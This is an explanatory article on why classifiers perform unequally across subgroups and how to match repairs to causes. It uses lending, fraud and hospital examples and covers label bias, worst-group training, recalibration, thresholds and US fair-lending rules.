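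A narrow range of predictions in a slice can also have more than one cause. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing the variance of the predictions, on the log-odds scale, inside and outside the slice, and then looking at the members' features. If the members are nearly identical, their predictions should be similar. If the members differ but their predictions are similar, the model may lack a feature that would separate them. If the predictions vary but the observed AUC is far below the expected AUC, the model needs refitting. The variance test that Ren and colleagues use assumes normally distributed predictions, which is unlikely to hold exactly, so a bootstrap comparison would be safer.

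### Weak features, few cases and different patterns

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory? (2018)* divides each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that remains with the best possible model on the recorded features. Bias is the error a model makes because its typical prediction differs from the best one, and variance is the error that depends on which cases happened to be in the training data. The gap between two groups is then

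Gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The paper proves that if the noise differs between groups, no model can close the error gap on average without more information or extra bias or variance. So a developer who keeps the same features can equalize the errors only by giving up the best available predictions.

Weak features and similar risks both appear as noise in this formula. Suppose the lender has no feature that separates slice B's 1% borrowers from its 9% borrowers. Everyone in the slice then looks like a 5% risk, and the best possible AUC is 0.5. A rent record that separates them would raise it to 0.71. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers often can't measure noise directly because they don't have the best possible model to compare with. A lender can instead train several strong models. If they all level off at about the same AUC, the lender can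 collect a new feature for a sample of borrowers and test whether it raises the AUC.

To check whether a slice has too few training cases, a developer can plot a learning curve. The developer trains the model with a quarter, half and all of the slice's training cases, and measures the slice's AUC each time on the same test set. If the AUC is still rising with all the cases included, more cases would probably help. Another sign of too few cases is that individual borrowers' scores change a lot when the developer retrains the model on different random samples.

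The developer can test whether default follows a different pattern in the slice by adding slice membership as an input to the model or by training a separate model for the slice. A higher AUC on held-out data is evidence of a different pattern. In a small slice, the AUC may not rise even when the pattern differs, because the separate model has few cases to learn from. The difference may also affect calibration more than ranking, as in Coots and colleagues' audit of the online lending platform.

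### Wrong and missing labels

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a bank often never learns whether a blocked payment was honest. Leaving these cases out can lower the AUC even though the model hasn't changed. In slice B, if a lender rejects everyone with a 9% risk, the remaining borrowers all have the same score, so the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.5. But if a bank counts every blocked payment as fraud, honest payments that the model wrongly blocked count as correct predictions.

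When investigators check some groups less thoroughly than others, they record more of those groups' frauds as honest, which adds false negatives to the labels. Suppose a group has 300 frauds and 700 honest claims, and the model's true AUC is 0.90. If investigators miss a random half of the frauds, the 150 they found are compared with 700 honest claims and 150 hidden frauds. The measured AUC is then (700 × 0.90 + 150 × 0.50) / 850, or about 0.83. If investigators check only high-scoring claims, the frauds they miss will have low scores, and the measured AUC may be too high.

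Chang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in medicine, where researchers who build risk models from hospital records often count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's sick patients enter the data as healthy. A model trained on these records underestimates the group's risk, and doctors who follow it may test the group even less.

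To measure the effect, the researchers simulated two groups of equal size, in which patients were sick if their risk score reached 5. In one group, doctors tested everyone who reached that score. In the other, the researchers raised the cut-off for testing in steps from 5 to 7, and patients below the cut-off had only a small chance of being tested. The researchers trained models on the recorded outcomes but evaluated them on the true ones.

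When doctors undertested the group with the higher average risk, the gaps in within-group and cross-group AUC both grew as the cut-off rose. When they undertested the lower-risk group, which had fewer sick patients to miss, the within-group gap was at most 0.01 and the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the results with correct labels. Gaps also appeared when the two groups had the same features but those features predicted illness differently in each group.

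Missed cases don't always harm the ranking. If doctors skip only the lowest-risk patients in each group, a model can still learn which patients are riskier, although it will underestimate the risk of those near the cut-off. Missed cases harm the ranking more when doctors choose whom to test in a group by signs that matter less in that group.

Chang and colleagues also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, for 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. The rates were significantly lower for Black patients on seven of nine common tests and didn't differ significantly on the other two. The comparison doesn't adjust for risk, so it doesn't prove undertesting, but it is a reason to check for it before using these tests as labels.

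A random check is the most direct way to detect bad labels. A lender can approve one in 20, chosen at random, of the applicants it would otherwise reject and count each of them 20 times in the evaluation. A fraud team can investigate a random sample of payments the model scored as safe. If the team finds much more hidden fraud in one group than in another, the ordinary records understate the first group's fraud rate.

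### Should performance be equal across groups?

Even with representative data, accurate labels and the best possible model, performance can differ between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. They compare several ways in which groups can differ:

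| Case | What differs between groups | What is the same | What accounts for unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | Risk for people with the same features | The features |
| Outcome shift | Risk for people with the same features | How common each set of features is | The scores of the best group-aware model |
| Label shift | The base rate | The features of positives, and of negatives | The outcomes, if the model ignores group |
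| Presentation shift | The features of positives or negatives | The base rate | The scores of the best group-aware model |

In outcome shift, the features help cause the outcome, as debt can cause default, while in presentation shift, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Real groups may differ in several of these ways at once.

Under label shift, a model can also have the same AUC in two groups while misestimating the risk in both. Suppose the groups are equally large and the only feature is whether someone has missed a phone bill. In each group, 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers have missed one, so the AUC is 0.80 in both. But if 5% of the first group defaults and 20% of the second, a missed bill means a 17% risk of default in the first group and a 50% risk in the second. A model that ignores group membership predicts 36% for both.

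Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual subgroup results. The analyst chooses something that might explain the gap, such as the features, and reweights the whole population until it matches the group in that respect. The remaining difference is

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

For example, suppose borrowers have a risk of either 5% or 20%, and a model predicts each borrower's risk exactly. In group A, 90% of borrowers have the lower risk, compared with 50% in group B. The Brier score is 0.059 for A and 0.104 for B, so the model seems worse for B. If the analyst reweights the population so that half its members have the lower risk, the model's Brier score is also 0.104 and T is zero, so the higher score in B comes from its mix of risks.

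However, a useless model can pass the same check. If it predicts 10% for everyone, its Brier score is 0.11 in both group B and the reweighted population, so T is again zero. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Matching on the features shows whether the groups differ after the adjustment, but not whether the model fits either group well. Matching on the scores tests whether people with the same score have the same risk, and a poor model can pass that test too.

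The method also needs people outside the group who resemble its members. If there are hardly any, the features will seem to explain the whole gap, whatever its cause. The way borrowers were selected can also cause problems. If a lender chose them using only the recorded features, a model that includes those features can still be right for people the lender rejected. But if loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, both the ordinary subgroup results and the controlled comparison may be wrong.

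Pfohl and colleagues tested the approach on two prediction tasks with US census data, divided by race and ethnicity. Telling the model a person's group improved predictions of public health insurance for nearly all groups but made little difference for income. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. This suggests that a single model is less suitable for the insurance task, though the researchers don't know the true causal structure of either task.

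Their argument depends on accurate prediction serving everyone's interests, which they assume but don't prove. A lender that can explain a gap by case mix has shown that retraining won't remove it, but people in the group where the model does worse still face more errors.

### Matching repairs to causes

| Cause | Repairs that may help | Repairs unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar true risks | None for the ranking | Retraining or reweighting |
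| Weak features | New features, or reviewers who have other information | More cases with the same features |
| Too few training cases | More cases from the slice | A separate model on the same few cases |
| A different pattern | A separate model, interaction terms or worst-group training | New thresholds alone |
| Wrong or missing labels | Random checks, then retraining | Any retraining on the old labels |
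| Scores too high or too low | Recalibration or a separate threshold | New training weights alone |

New data is often the only repair for weak features. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which used health records, concluded that improving on standard training may require larger effective samples or less noise. New data need not make predictions worse for other groups, but it costs money, and labels can be especially expensive. To observe 50 defaults among rejected applicants with a 20% default rate, a lender would have to approve about 250 of them and absorb the losses.

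Separate models work best when the slice's pattern differs from that of the other data and the slice is large enough. They didn't help in Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data. But in the census income task, separate models corrected a calibration fault for people in the "Other" racial category, while adding race to a shared model did not. The training data may have included too few of these people for the shared model to learn their pattern.

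Reweighting gives rare cases more influence in training, sometimes at the expense of others. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) compares a reweighting method called LSR with an ordinary neural network. On credit card defaults, LSR was more accurate in the worst group (39% versus 29%) and had nearly the same average accuracy across groups (63% versus 64%). On taxi data, LSR was again more accurate in the worst group (63% versus 57%), but its average accuracy was lower (68% versus 75%).

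### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. Worst-group training instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst at the time.

Kim and colleagues applied this to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data. TabPFN classifies a new case by a weighted vote of labelled training cases. In a simulation where two minority groups made up 10% of the training data, only 23% of the vote on a typical minority case came from its own group. After they retrained a small part of the model that sets the weights, 0.016% of its parameters, this share rose to 56%. They clustered the training cases within each outcome and trained on the worst cluster, without giving the model group labels.

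Their tests define a group by an attribute and an outcome together, such as women who defaulted.

| Data | Average accuracy, before | Average accuracy, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | 64.8% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 60.4% |
| Average of five datasets | 73.8% | 79.3% | 47.9% | 72.6% |
| Income, Arizona | 78.2% | 78.8% | 59.9% | 70.4% |
| Income, Massachusetts | 83.0% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 70.9% |

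The average gains are large, but in Massachusetts the method lowered the worst group's accuracy. A second version, which trains against mixtures of predictions from different subsets of the data, also lowered it, to 72.8%. One possible reason is that the clusters didn't match the groups in the test. So a lender can't assume that worst-group training will help the group it cares about.

The gains also don't show that the model ranks people better. Because the groups are defined partly by outcome, accuracy among defaulters is the share of defaulters the model catches, and lowering the threshold would raise that share without retraining. For the lender's thick-file borrowers, a threshold of 1.97 catches 31% of defaulters and correctly passes 98% of repayers, an average of 64%. A threshold of 0.735 catches 77% of defaulters and correctly passes 77% of repayers, and the AUC is unchanged because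 the scores are the same. To distinguish better ranking from the effect of a lower threshold, researchers would need to report within-group AUCs or compare the method with an ordinary model at a lower threshold.

### Recalibration, separate thresholds and human review

If a slice's probabilities are wrong but its ranking is good, the lender can recalibrate them:

log-odds of new prediction = a + b × log-odds of old prediction

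For example, if a model predicts 10% for everyone in a slice where 20% default, setting b to 1 and a to 0.81 corrects it. The same adjustment would turn a prediction of 5% into 10.6%. As long as b is positive, the order of borrowers within the slice stays the same, and so does the slice's AUC. If the scores within a slice are pure noise, as they are for the thin-file borrowers, the best value of b is zero, and the model predicts the slice's default rate for everyone.

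Small slices make a and b hard to estimate, so Van Klaveren and colleagues used shrinkage to estimate them for each hospital. In simulations with 40 hospitals of 200 patients each, AUCs based on these estimates had a typical error of 0.028, compared with 0.047 for ordinary AUCs. But the shrinkage-based AUCs overstated the weakest hospital's true AUC of 0.66 by an average of 0.051.

Recalibration can hurt the group whose predictions it corrects. In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, better-calibrated predictions would have meant higher interest rates and fewer approvals for Black borrowers.

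Separate thresholds change who gets a loan without changing the scores. Suppose the lender declines everyone who scores above 1.645, which turns away 5% of thick-file repayers but 19% of thin-file repayers. Raising the thin-file threshold to 2.02 lowers the share of thin-file repayers turned away to 5%. The lender then approves about 137 more thin-file borrowers, of whom 27 default. If it can make only a fixed number of loans, it must turn away 137 more thick-file applicants, of whom about 116 would have repaid and 21 defaulted. Total defaults rise by about six, and most of the harm falls on thick-file applicants who would have repaid.

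Human review can help if reviewers have information that the model lacks. If the lender uses the score to decline 180 of its 1,000 thin-file applicants, it turns away about 36 defaulters and 144 repayers. Reviewers who caught half the defaulters and wrongly declined a tenth of the repayers would also decline 180 people, but 100 of them would be defaulters. A lender should measure the reviewers' error rates before relying on them, because a reviewer who sees only the same thin file may do no better than the model.

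Sending only uncertain cases to reviewers can delay decisions for some groups more than others. *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019) found that a model's uncertainty rose with patients' age, as did the death rate, and was slightly higher for women than for men. Older patients and women would therefore face review delays more often, even if the model were equally good for everyone.

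### Legal limits on repairs

In the US, a lender may build separate models for thin and thick credit files but not for Black and white applicants. Regulation B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), forbids creditors to consider a prohibited basis, such as race or sex, in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. This also rules out calibrating scores or setting thresholds by race. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it and the CFPB's commentary allows any system to favour applicants aged 62 or older.

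The CFPB's April 2026 rule also narrowed another route, special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer loans to a class of people who would probably not get them on ordinary terms. Lenders could previously define that class by a protected trait. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule prohibits or restricts targeting by characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

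Both sides of the argument are now in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging a New Jersey rule on disparate impact, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Better features and more accurate labels for all applicants avoid this conflict, because the lender doesn't need to treat anyone differently by race.

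### Checking whether the failure moved

A repair can improve one slice by making another worse, even if the overall result hardly changes. The 2019 study of health records trained many versions of one neural network and compared their results for men and women. Versions that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 between the areas under their precision-recall curves. The trade-off between the oldest adults and other patients was weaker. Retraining alone may therefore shift a model's errors between slices, so a developer should compare the repaired model with ordinary retrained versions of the old one.

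The basic check is to run both models on the same held-out people and compare every slice, not just the one the developer tried to repair. The comparison should cover ranking within slices, calibration, and true and false positive rates at the threshold the lender will use. It also helps to list everyone whose decision changed, by slice and outcome. In the threshold example, this list would include the 116 thick-file repayers who lost their loans.

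The developer should then search for weak slices again, because the new model may fail on a combination that nobody checked. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses trees to find weak subgroups in one set of patients and measures them again in another. A minimum of 50 people per subgroup was a practical balance between stable results and keeping enough subgroups. For an AUC, 50 is usually too few, since a slice of 50 borrowers with a 5% default rate has only two or three defaulters.

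A repair that passes these checks can still fail later, when the borrowers or the economy change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes SHIFT, a method that splits a rise in average loss into the part due to a different mix of people and the part due to different outcomes for people with the same features. SHIFT then searches for subgroups in which either part is large, using a minimum subgroup size and a minimum change that the analyst sets in advance. For example, the average loss may rise because more thin-file borrowers apply, even though the model is no worse for any of them. But if thin-file borrowers with the same records start to default more often, the lender needs to recalibrate or retrain the model.
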